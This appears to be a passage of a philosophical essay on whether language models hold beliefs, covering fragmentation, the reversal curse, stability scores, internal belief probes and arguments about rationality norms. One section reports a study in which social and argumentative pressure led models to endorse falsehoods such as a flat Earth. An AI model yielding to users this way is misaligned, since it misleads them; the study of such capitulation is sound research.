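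Using access tables requires no assumptions about how the subject stores its information. Elga and Rayo compare using them to describing the drinkers in a bar full of alien species, who might have the same information available in the same situation even if their brains had nothing in common. The tables are therefore easy to extend to language models, though few philosophers, if any, seem to have done so. The literature on fragmentation is about people, and the case for applying it to models has to come mostly from experiments run for other purposes.

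### One fact, two cues

The simplest reason to treat one believer's beliefs as divided is that the believer can retrieve a piece of information from one cue but not from another. Elga and Rayo's example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H, but he struggles to answer when someone asks who lives in 23-H. His memory is like a phone book, which lists names alphabetically and is nearly useless to someone who has only a number.

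Language models have a well-known version of Jack's problem, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. A model that has learned a fact in one order often cannot answer a question that needs it in the other. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 79% to 33% when they reversed their questions about celebrities' parents. The comparison is fair only if the reversed question follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against just swapping the two ends of a sentence, since nobody should infer from "Fido is a dog" that a dog is Fido.

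The likely cause is the order of words in the training text. Training a network to predict "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk club" doesn't train it to predict "the Boardwalk club" after "Oasis". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a network trained only in the forward order scores the right answer to a reversed question no higher than any wrong one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to rule out another explanation, that models haven't learned that "is the parent of" reverses "is the child of". When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

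Models from 2025 still have the problem, though they store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Two questions supplied the article's text up to the answer, to test whether the model had stored the fact at all. Four asked about the fact without that help, two in the original direction and two in reverse. The other four were multiple-choice versions. The models answered each question eight times.

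For each question, Calderon and colleagues calculated correct answers as a share of all correct and incorrect answers. A model had *encoded* a fact if this share was above one half for at least one of the two questions that supplied the text. It *knew* the fact only if the share was above one half for all four unaided questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without working notes. This failure rate includes trouble with phrasing as well as with direction, because failing one of the four questions was enough for a fact to count as not known.

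The definitions of "encoded" and "known" resemble two ways of describing a divided believer. "Encoded" is close to Stalnaker's rule that one fragment is enough for belief, while "known" requires the information to be available under every condition tested. In effect, Calderon and colleagues built a small access table for each fact without using the theory.

They also found that the models had more trouble answering reversed questions than direct ones, but picked the right answer from a list equally well for both. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. No single credence in "Gretl" explains both replies, since the first fits a low credence and the second a high one. An access table can represent her beliefs by giving each kind of question its own row. It can do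 the same for a model that can pick a name from a list but couldn't produce it.

The language of a question may be another such cue. If French websites date the bridge to 1904 and English ones to 1898, a model could give each date in the corresponding language. The interpreter should count this as two fragments only if the model's other answers in French fit a 1904 opening and its other answers in English fit 1898. Otherwise a bad translation or a random draw would explain the mismatch just as well.

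This shows that a model's information can depend on the cue, but it supports only part of the theory. A model with the reversal curse is like Jack, who has information in one row of his table and nothing in the other. The bridge example requires a model like the witness, who has contrary information in two rows. This is a stronger requirement, because the exam-style questions have to bring out a definite belief that the answer is 1904, not just a failure to find 1898.

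Training that removes the reversal curse may still leave the information stored in two places. Some training methods hide words in the middle of a text and have the model fill them in, which gives it practice in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained this way and found little sign of a single representation that served both directions; the models seemed to store the forward and reverse facts as separate entries. An interpretationist who uses access tables can still treat such a model as undivided, since it answers both questions. A philosopher who thinks fragments must match something in the subject's internal workings would have to say that the model is still divided, even though its answers no longer show it.

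### When fragments explain too much

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments are not psychologically real and that explanations in terms of them are trivial. His example is a man he calls Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict in the way Lewis's did. Magellan acts on some of these beliefs at one time and on a conflicting one at another. A fragmentation theorist would explain this by saying that different fragments are active at different times. Norby argues that a fragment's being active consists in its guiding behaviour, so the explanation amounts to saying that Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act as if they are parallel.

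Norby also doesn't think that psychology will supply the fragments. Whether someone retrieves a memory depends on how recently and how often she has used it, and on what cues are present. If she can't name the capital of Oregon when asked, seeing "Sal_" may remind her. Such cues pick out single memories and don't follow the boundaries between the brain's memory systems. A person might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that everything with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could bring back the first two beliefs but not the third, even if the brain stored all three in one place.

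The worry is more pressing for language models, because an interpreter can ask one as many differently worded questions as she likes. If we treat each of the thirteen replies about the bridge as placing the opening either before 1900 or later, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sets of replies, and an access table with thirteen rows can fit any of them. Limiting the number of fragments does not remove the worry by itself. A table with only two fragments can also fit any set of replies if the interpreter sorts the prompts after seeing them, because she can put every prompt that got "before 1900" in one fragment and the rest in the other.

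The interpreter does much better if she sorts the prompts by style beforehand. If every prompt in a group must get the same answer, two groups allow only four of the 8,192 possible sets of answers. A realistic version would allow for some noise and fit somewhat more. Elga and Rayo ask for conditions fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible and coarse enough to describe it systematically. For language models, this should mean that the interpreter uses fewer fragments than prompts, draws their boundaries before she sees the answers, and correctly predicts the answers to questions she hasn't asked.

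Norby would reply that once researchers know which wordings produce which answers, they can predict the answers without talking about fragments. This would be right if each wording affected just one answer. But a fragment is supposed to be a body of beliefs that belong together, so it also predicts answers to new questions. Queen Victoria died in January 1901. If exam-style wording brings out a fragment in which the bridge opened in 1904, the model should answer no when asked in that style whether she could have crossed it, and yes when asked in leaflet style. A list of wordings and the dates they produce does not predict this unless someone adds that the model will reason from the date. If the answers about Victoria don't follow the dates, the interpreter should give up the fragments.

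Smolin and Wilder's results are some evidence against dividing models too readily, because adding a second hidden number did not improve their predictions, at least for questions that didn't depend on recall.

Norby also objects that fragmentation makes belief too easy. If believing something only requires acting on it in *some* circumstances, then people believe many things that they merely go along with. Suppose a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but still says "the man with the gold tooth" for the rest of the conversation. Similarly, when a user mentions in passing that a bridge opened in 1904, a chatbot may write as though that were true while telling everyone else 1898. An interpreter can partly separate the cases by asking the model, in the same conversation, whether the date is right, because a model that is merely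 going along with it will usually stop when asked. Elga and Rayo's stricter standard, that a belief should show in many kinds of behaviour and not just in one chat, also helps, though neither test draws a sharp line.

### Both dates in one conversation

Lewis kept his contradictory beliefs because he did not use the conflicting fragments together. The obvious experiment with a language model is to bring its fragments together in one conversation. The interpreter asks about the bridge in leaflet style, then in exam style, and then asks how old the bridge was in 1910. The answer should be 12 years by one date and 6 by the other.

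We have good reason to expect the fragments to merge, because both dates are in the context window, where the network can use them. Elga and Rayo's decision theory assumes local coherence, which guarantees that obvious logical information becomes available as the subject's attention moves. The conflict between two dates for one bridge, a few lines apart, is surely obvious. A believer should notice it and settle on one date, or say that it isn't sure.

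If the model settles on a date, the interpreter still has to check whether it is just repeating the last one in the text. She can run the conversation again with the questions in the other order. A model that weighs the two dates should tend to choose the same one both times, while one that repeats the last date will switch. Even if the model really merges its beliefs, the change would normally last only as long as the conversation, whereas Lewis had to correct his map of Princeton only once.

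Writing working notes can help a model bring fragments together without a second question from the user. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reversed questions. The notes may supply the missing cue, much as Jack might run through his neighbours' names until he reached Beatrice.

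A model's answers may stay consistent within a conversation even when the fragment guiding them changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions to separate two failures. In the first, two of the model's answers contradict each other. In the second, the answers stay consistent, but the object to which the model gives the highest probability changes during the game. An interpreter who looks only for contradictions would miss the second failure and might mistake a switch between fragments for a merger of them.

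If the two dates do not merge, the fragments may govern different kinds of behaviour rather than different times. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's about Ron, who plays excellent chess but gives his classmates sincere and terrible advice about their games. Ron's playing and his advice draw on different beliefs at the same moment. A model that writes "1904" in a history and answers "before 1900" to a yes-or-no question in the same conversation could be divided in the same way.

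Or the model may have failed to connect two things it believes. Egan also describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on the computer. When the computer wouldn't start, he felt foolish, because he knew that it needed electricity. ChatGPT may have done something similar when it named a man who had walked across the Channel and then denied that anyone could. The comparison would be good if ChatGPT had withdrawn its claim about the man as soon as someone pointed out the conflict.

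But the model may still answer 1898 to one leaflet-style question and 1904 to the next after the interpreter has pointed out the conflict. Both dates are then in the context window, and the task and style are the same. She cannot appeal to fragmentation in this case, because the two fragments would be operating in the same circumstances. The answers are an ordinary contradiction, and the coherence constraint counts against attributing either date to the model.

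## Fewer beliefs: attributing belief only where answers hold steady

An interpreter who has to drop both dates for the bridge can still keep most of the beliefs she has attributed to the model. The model may answer every time that the bridge crosses a river, that 1898 came before 1904 and that Paris is the capital of France. She could credit it with those beliefs and with no belief about whether the bridge opened before 1900. To do this, she needs a way to decide which answers are steady enough to indicate beliefs.

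Eric Schwitzgebel recommends something similar in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, so a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best. For chatbots he introduces "belief\*", which drops that requirement. A model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, until it gets new evidence, it consistently gives this answer to a direct question, relies on it when answering related ones, and rarely denies it or anything that plainly follows from it. Interpretationists, who don't require consciousness, could treat these as conditions on belief itself.

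The models Schwitzgebel tried in early 2025 did well on questions about Paris but badly on other questions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, giving its atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well get this right, but the approach applies to any question they still answer inconsistently. Schwitzgebel expects no sharp boundary for when to attribute a belief, and thinks an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

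### Between believing and not believing

This view rests on an account of human belief from Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match a certain pattern of dispositions well enough. The believer will say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprise if she finds none, and infer that the fridge isn't empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

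Some people have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies that he does, but when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. Schwitzgebel holds that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't believe it" is simply right. On his view, once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

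Geraldine's state is different from uncertainty. Someone who is 60% sure that her son smokes will hesitate both at lunch and at two in the morning, whereas Geraldine is confident of opposite things at those two times. A model is more like Geraldine if it gives a flat yes to some wordings of a question about the bridge and a flat no to others. If it always answered "probably, about 60%", it would have a steady credence.

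Elga and Rayo's access tables could describe Geraldine too, with one row for lunch and another for the small hours. Unlike theirs, Schwitzgebel's account doesn't need the rows to form a tidy pattern. But he concedes that if people like Geraldine were the norm, the patterns that define beliefs would have little purpose. Likewise, if a language model turned out to be in between believing and not believing on most subjects, there would be little point in describing it in terms of beliefs.

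Some philosophers reject the account because it deals only with surface patterns. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) describes deep accounts, which identify a belief with something that causes the surface pattern. On such an account, Geraldine might have a definite belief that her behaviour does not reveal. Interpretationists can't say this, so they have good reason to take in-between cases seriously.

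### A stability score for the bridge

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures how consistently a model shows a trait, such as truthfulness, by how far its scores differ from a given value over a chosen range of inputs. A simpler score is enough for the bridge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the interpreter tests the model in five settings, with five wordings in each, and gets four answers to every wording.

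| Setting | Answers that fit "before 1900" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question in leaflet style | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Yes-or-no question in exam style | 5 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Request for a short history | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Request for a list of everything in the town that opened before 1900 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Yes-or-no question, after which the user replies "That's wrong" (final answer) | 8 of 20 | 0.40 |

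Her score is a weighted average of the shares:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here a₁ is the share in the leaflet setting, and so on down the table. The weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1 and represent how much each setting matters. She also picks a threshold, t. If S is at least t, she says the model believes the bridge opened before 1900. If S is 1 − t or less, she says it believes the opposite. Other values of S fall between these two cases.

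| Settings that count | Score | Verdict at t = 0.8 | Verdict at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet-style questions only | 0.95 | Believes it | Believes it |
| The four without a challenge, weighted by everyday use (80% leaflet, 10% list, 5% exam, 5% history) | 0.86 | Believes it | In between |
| The four without a challenge, weighted equally | 0.55 | In between | In between |
| All five, weighted equally | 0.52 | In between | In between |

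With a threshold of 0.7, the verdict can even reverse. Someone who counts only leaflet-style questions will say the model believes the bridge opened before 1900, and someone who counts only exam-style questions will say it believes the opposite.

Only some subjects are this sensitive to the seemingly arbitrary choice of weights. Suppose the model names Paris as the capital of France at least 95% of the time in every setting. A weighted average is never lower than the lowest number in it, so the score for Paris will be at least 0.95 whatever the weights. For the bridge, the score can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95. An interpreter who reports that range instead of a single score doesn't have to decide which settings are normal.

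If the interpreter wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the model believes something, the answer depends on what she wants it for. Schwitzgebel describes a child who remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone wondering how the child will do in a quiz on dates might say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but might not say so in another context. He says the child's state of mind is the same in both contexts, and only the best description of it changes. Similarly, a tourist office could reasonably say that the model believes the bridge opened before 1900, and a bridge inspector could reasonably decline to say so.

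An interpreter who attributes belief only where a model's answers agree may end up with beliefs that are consistent only because of how she sorted the answers. Positing a new believer wherever answers conflict carries the same risk. She can guard against it by selecting beliefs with one set of questions and testing them with another. For example, if the model consistently names Paris as the capital of France when asked directly, its plan for a trip to the French capital should include a ticket to Paris.

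### Four criteria for something inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find a model's stable beliefs from its behaviour alone. A researcher can offer a person bets to learn how likely she thinks rain is, but a model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a network, so Herrmann and Levinstein adapt radical interpretation to use this access. They look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern of activity that marks sentences as true or false and that the network uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria for such a representation, each a matter of degree.

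Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where one would expect the model to be right. This applies the truth constraint to a pattern of activity instead of a speaker. Researchers have to start with plain matters, as the linguist did with her rabbit, so they can't use a question like whether humans have free will as a test. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity, but decided that reasonableness was much harder to test.

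Accuracy isn't enough because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested had this problem. Their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when the sentences were negated.

Coherence requires the representation to be nearly consistent, to stay the same under rewording and to extend to compound sentences. A model that marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as a representation of the truth.

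Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, since without it researchers could read beliefs only on the subjects they used to develop the method. Uniformity is also not enough on its own, because a network could mark something other than truth in the same way on every subject.

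The use criterion requires the network to rely on the representation as a believer would. If researchers alter a model's activity so that the model marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the representation probably guided its advice. Use is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on the believer's goals. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

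Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activity along the directions the probes had found reliably changed their behavior. Diverse training data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, roughly as one would expect of a model with steady beliefs about only some things, but a model that was mildly incoherent about everything could have the same average.

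### Why behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and build the whole defence on it, without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions, may carry over to other topics and has to be fairly coherent. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, so she may drop it when she leaves the courtroom, while belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence. Telling the two apart requires changing the stakes and the evidence and watching what the subject does. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to do this.

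They support the general point with an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had to see birds flying before they could ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, some fish find their way in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists studied one of their reflexes in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish, but they learned that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched the fish catch prey. This led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

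For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and the earlier text in the context window. The stability score for the bridge is based on varying only the prompt and, in one setting, the earlier text, so by their standard it is a modest start.

They think researchers can do all this while largely setting aside the question of whether models have mental states. Interpretationists have a stronger reason to put behaviour first, since they think the pattern of behaviour across settings determines whether a model has mental states. Herrmann and Levinstein's complaint that models offer too little behaviour is also less persuasive now that models run programs and carry out long tasks than it was in 2024, when they could write that models did no long-term planning. Even their use criterion doesn't always require looking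 inside the model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies it using only outputs, by asking for a model's beliefs and decisions in separate context windows and testing whether they fit.

### Arguing a model out of the obvious

If a model consistently says that the Earth is round until a user argues with it, does it believe it? In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models keep well-supported positions under pressure. They call a belief core if so much else depends on it that people tend to protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it.

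The researchers chose five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected them at first. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, none of which included evidence about the statement itself.

| Kind of pressure | What the user argues |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | The model only repeats its training data, so it doesn't know anything |
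| Relational | Partners trust each other, so the model must choose between the user and anonymous texts |
| Concession exploitation | The model has admitted some uncertainty and must now apply it to this claim |
| Meta-argumentative | The model always concedes a point and then finds a graceful way out |

Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five fresh conversations with each model about each statement, with the temperature at zero. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment, but not if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

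Relational pressure was enough to make all eight older models give way, typically within three to eight turns, but several newer models resisted it. In supplementary notes to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 held firm on all five subjects through 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. But when they instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and pressed it at length about the Moon landing, it ended up withholding judgment, which it represented as 50%.

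By the May 2026 version, Sokol and colleagues had found a way to make every newer model back down too. These models usually conceded first that their confidence reflected only their training data, then extended this concession to factual claims in general, and finally gave up the particular claim.

These results are less damaging than they seem, because one capitulation in five conversations was enough to count as a failure. If a model has a 20% chance of giving way in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it gives way at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Sokol and colleagues say clearly that they tested whether a model ever failed, not how often, but an interpreter who wants a stability score needs the frequency.

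### No belief, new belief or good manners

A model that ends up saying the Earth is flat may never have had a belief about the Earth's shape. It may instead have changed its mind because of what the user said, or it may just be going along with the user. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If a model had no belief, it should be about as easy to argue out of the false statement as out of the true one. Sokol and colleagues argued only for the false statements, but in a few conversations the model returned to the true one without being argued back. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution is false, but when the user demanded that it repeat this plainly, it refused and withdrew what it had written. GPT-5-mini also recovered on several subjects. Since the user was still pressing for the false answer, these reversals suggest that the models leaned towards the true one all along.

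A model that was learning from testimony should take account of who is speaking and how plausible the claim is. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) has a design that could test this. It gives a model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and varies the temperature, the reliability of the source and how trusting the model is supposed to be. The same could be done with capitals and sums. A country can move its capital after a model's training ends, so a user's word is a little evidence about Spain's capital but none about 2 + 2. A model that responded sensibly to testimony would therefore give up Madrid more readily than arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues could not isolate such differences because they used only one statement per subject and adapted their arguments to the replies.

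If a model agrees with a false claim only to be polite, its answer doesn't count against its believing the truth. On Schwitzgebel's account, a man who denies having beer because a gunman is threatening him still believes that he has some, since he will behave normally once the gunman leaves. An interpreter can check for similar behavior in a model that has agreed that the Earth is flat by asking it, in the same conversation, for the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the model still plans the route for a globe, it agreed only to be polite.

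By contrast, after agreeing, GPT-4o described a world in which ships recede without dipping below the horizon. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, this fits pretence as well as it fits a real change of belief. They told the models not to merely entertain the claim and excluded replies marked as hypothetical, but a model can pretend without saying so. GPT-5.2 offered to accept a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but refused to affirm it as a fact, which is very close to Bratman's distinction between acceptance and belief.

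Sokol and colleagues also emphasise that the models held out while they had a rebuttal and gave way when they ran out of them, which suggests to the researchers that no commitment was a fixed point. This is reasonable evidence that the models lack core beliefs, but weaker evidence that they lack beliefs altogether. Someone who abandons arithmetic because she can't refute a sceptic is following reasons, though much too readily, and it is hard to describe her mistake without mentioning what she believed before. Sokol and colleagues say their argument doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. They predict that people facing the same script would more often concede the argument and keep the belief, but they didn't test any people. The prediction is plausible, since philosophy students regularly lose arguments to sceptics about the external world and still believe that it exists.

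### Whether a few beliefs are enough

Davidson would object to attributing beliefs one at a time, because a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs. An interpreter can't attribute the belief that the bridge crosses a river without attributing other beliefs too.

Davidson's argument requires a belief to be accompanied by enough related beliefs, not by any particular one, so a model with no settled belief about the bridge's date may still have other beliefs about the bridge. It may answer consistently about what bridges are for, which river this one crosses and which towns it joins. In Schwitzgebel's chemistry example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order even in the reply that began by misplacing iron. If it also lists them correctly in other conversations, an interpreter can credit it with beliefs about their order and treat the opening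 line as a slip.

Ward and colleagues tested very small clusters of this kind. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, and counted a model as coherent if it accepted the third claim whenever it accepted the first two. A cluster would need many more links to give content to a belief. Nobody has a principled figure for how many, either for models or for people.

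Clusters also overlap, so instability in central beliefs is more serious than instability in peripheral ones. Every belief about the bridge's age depends on arithmetic. If a model concedes that 2 + 2 = 5 but still subtracts dates correctly, its beliefs about ages have survived and the concession was only verbal. If its subtraction changes too, the interpreter has to stop attributing many beliefs to it for the rest of that conversation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) could help here because it treats a belief's stability as dependent on its relations to other beliefs. The study found little exact coherence in the models' representations, but it treats the departures as something to investigate rather than a reason to give up the framework.

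Local clusters fit less well with Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, since a network might represent truth one way for bridges and another way for chemistry. They allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though without a single belief-like representation. This matters little to an interpretationist, who doesn't require one.

The drawback of her caution is that it leaves her with no belief to use in predicting the model's next answer about the date. The beliefs she still attributes to the model, about rivers and towns, don't help. She can still expect a yes about 95% of the time in leaflet style and 25% of the time in exam style, but she gets those frequencies from her table and could use them just as well if the model had no beliefs.

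## No beliefs: explaining answers without rationality

If the interpreter needs only those frequencies for the model's answers about the date, a sceptic will ask why she needs to attribute beliefs to it for its answers about Paris or the river. The sceptic thinks she should never have presumed that the model was rational, because something else explains both its right and wrong answers. Defenders of this view argue mostly from what developers train a language model to do, and less from its contradictions than one might expect.

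### Bob and BOT

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Alice doesn't trust Bob's geography, so she asks a simple chatbot called BOT and gets the same answer. She might naturally say that Bob and BOT both knew.

Shanahan thinks that "knew" means much less when Alice says it of BOT than when she says it of Bob. Bob realises that a person has asked him something, and he answers to inform her. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or ask somebody who has been there. BOT is a network plus software that puts Alice's question at the end of a script in which a clever assistant has already answered a few others, so the most likely continuation is another answer.

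Shanahan argues that the network alone is not the kind of thing that can know where Burundi is. It perhaps knows that the word "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but only in the sense that it knows "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that anyone could know. The network performs the same task when it completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong, a sentence about Frodo Baggins or a nursery rhyme, though only the sentence about Armstrong has to match a real event.

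The whole chatbot could in principle have beliefs, but Shanahan denies that a simple one does. On his account, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can correct them using evidence from the world, and BOT has nothing outside itself to check its words against. Wikipedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks Wikipedia believes it.

This argument would apply equally to a chatbot that never contradicted itself, so it has little to do with the coherence constraint. It is closer to Davidson's later argument that a child's belief is about a table because a table caused it. One reply is that a network trained to predict words may have developed mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. Shanahan answers that no mechanism in the bare network can be sensitive to truth, since the network has no access to anything that makes a sentence true. That seems too strong, because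 some of the people who wrote the training text had been to Rwanda, so a mechanism could respond to the truth indirectly, as most people's beliefs about Rwanda do. Shanahan could still say that most people, unlike BOT, can go to Rwanda and check.

### Going to look at the pot

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that "language models don't literally have beliefs" was shorthand. It meant that it is not always appropriate to speak of belief when a model produces a statement, even if it would be appropriate for a human who made the same statement. Shanahan follows Wittgenstein in asking how people should use a word, and avoids claims about what a thing really is. He rejects many readers' interpretation of the earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, as saying that models cannot have beliefs because they are *just* predictors of text.

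Shanahan suggests that the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like one in which somebody asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in, and then speaks and acts differently because of what she found. A chatbot that only converses can't do this. A system that takes in images comes a little closer, one that can retrieve web pages or run code comes closer still, and one that controls a robot comes closest of the three. At each step, people need fewer caveats when they speak of the system's beliefs.

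Many chatbots can now do more than BOT could. If a model opens the county's register of bridges, finds the date 1904 and corrects its earlier answer, it has done something quite like looking into the pot. Shanahan's argument therefore applies most strongly to the thirteen replies about the bridge, which the model gave without consulting anything.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, complains more broadly that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to chatbots. The complaint depends little on incoherent behaviour. DeVita grants that a story about a chatbot's beliefs can be coherent and may explain what the chatbot does, but objects that such stories imply states like those of living creatures. Interpretationists who don't think belief requires such states can mostly accept the warning about vocabulary. Inconsistency matters more to the neutral terms DeVita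 offers instead. A system is in a "K-state", the counterpart of knowledge, if it returns a single true answer with certainty, and in a "B-state", the counterpart of belief, if its answers come with degrees of certainty. The split over the bridge rules out a K-state but is compatible with a B-state.

### Toasters and irrational people

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) separate two questions that people easily confuse: whether a system meets the norms of rationality, and whether those norms apply to it at all. The argument that bears most directly on contradiction starts from this distinction. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she falls short of norms that apply to her, while a toaster is *arational* because no norms of rationality apply to it.

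Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models, unlike toasters, have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Hofweber and colleagues object that people can learn things from an object that knows nothing. For example, a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow has no knowledge of wildlife.

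They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but representing something is not always believing it. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't. But if she falsely *believes* it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

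The internal states of a pretrained model have a different standard. Pretraining adjusts them until the network's probabilities match the text, so a state that helps with this meets the standard whether or not it represents anything accurately. This holds even if the network contains a detailed model of the world. If a false but simpler picture of the world made the text easier to learn, it would work better than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not generally have beliefs.

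A similar argument applies to consistency. The internet contains contradictions, so a network that learned it faithfully would contradict itself too, and requiring consistency would conflict with the network's purpose. If tourist websites and engineering papers disagree about the bridge, a pretrained model that completes a leaflet with 1898 and a technical paper with 1904 has predicted the text well. Writing 1904 in both would make it a worse model of the text, even if 1904 were correct.

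Hofweber and colleagues contrast this with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. The contrast is weaker than that suggests, because people learn most of their history from books, and books contradict each other. The difference must be in the purpose of the learning. A historian who reads two dates for the opening of a bridge wants to know when it opened, while pretraining rewards a network for being able to reproduce both dates.

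### What training for truth changes

Developers usually train a chatbot further, and human raters may reward it for being truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think this can change the standard that applies to its internal states. Training now selects those states partly because they help to produce true statements, so a state that represents something falsely fails at part of its function. States held to this standard can be beliefs. Coherence norms then apply too, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, and at least one of them must fail the standard.

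They also describe other ways for truth to become the standard:

| How the model comes about | Can it have beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on ordinary text | Generally not |
| Pretraining on text that happens to be true | Not for that reason |
| Pretraining on text that somebody chose because it was true | Arguably yes |
| Further training that rewards truthfulness | It may well |
| A camera that affects its internal states much as sight affects ours | It may well |

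An interpretationist should be uneasy about the second and third rows. Two developers could train networks on exactly the same true sentences, where one developer checked that they were true and the other was lucky. The networks could end up with identical weights and answer every question identically, yet on this view only the first might have beliefs. Belief would then depend on how a network was made, as a banknote's genuineness depends on who printed it. Interpretationists must attribute the same beliefs to both networks or none to either.

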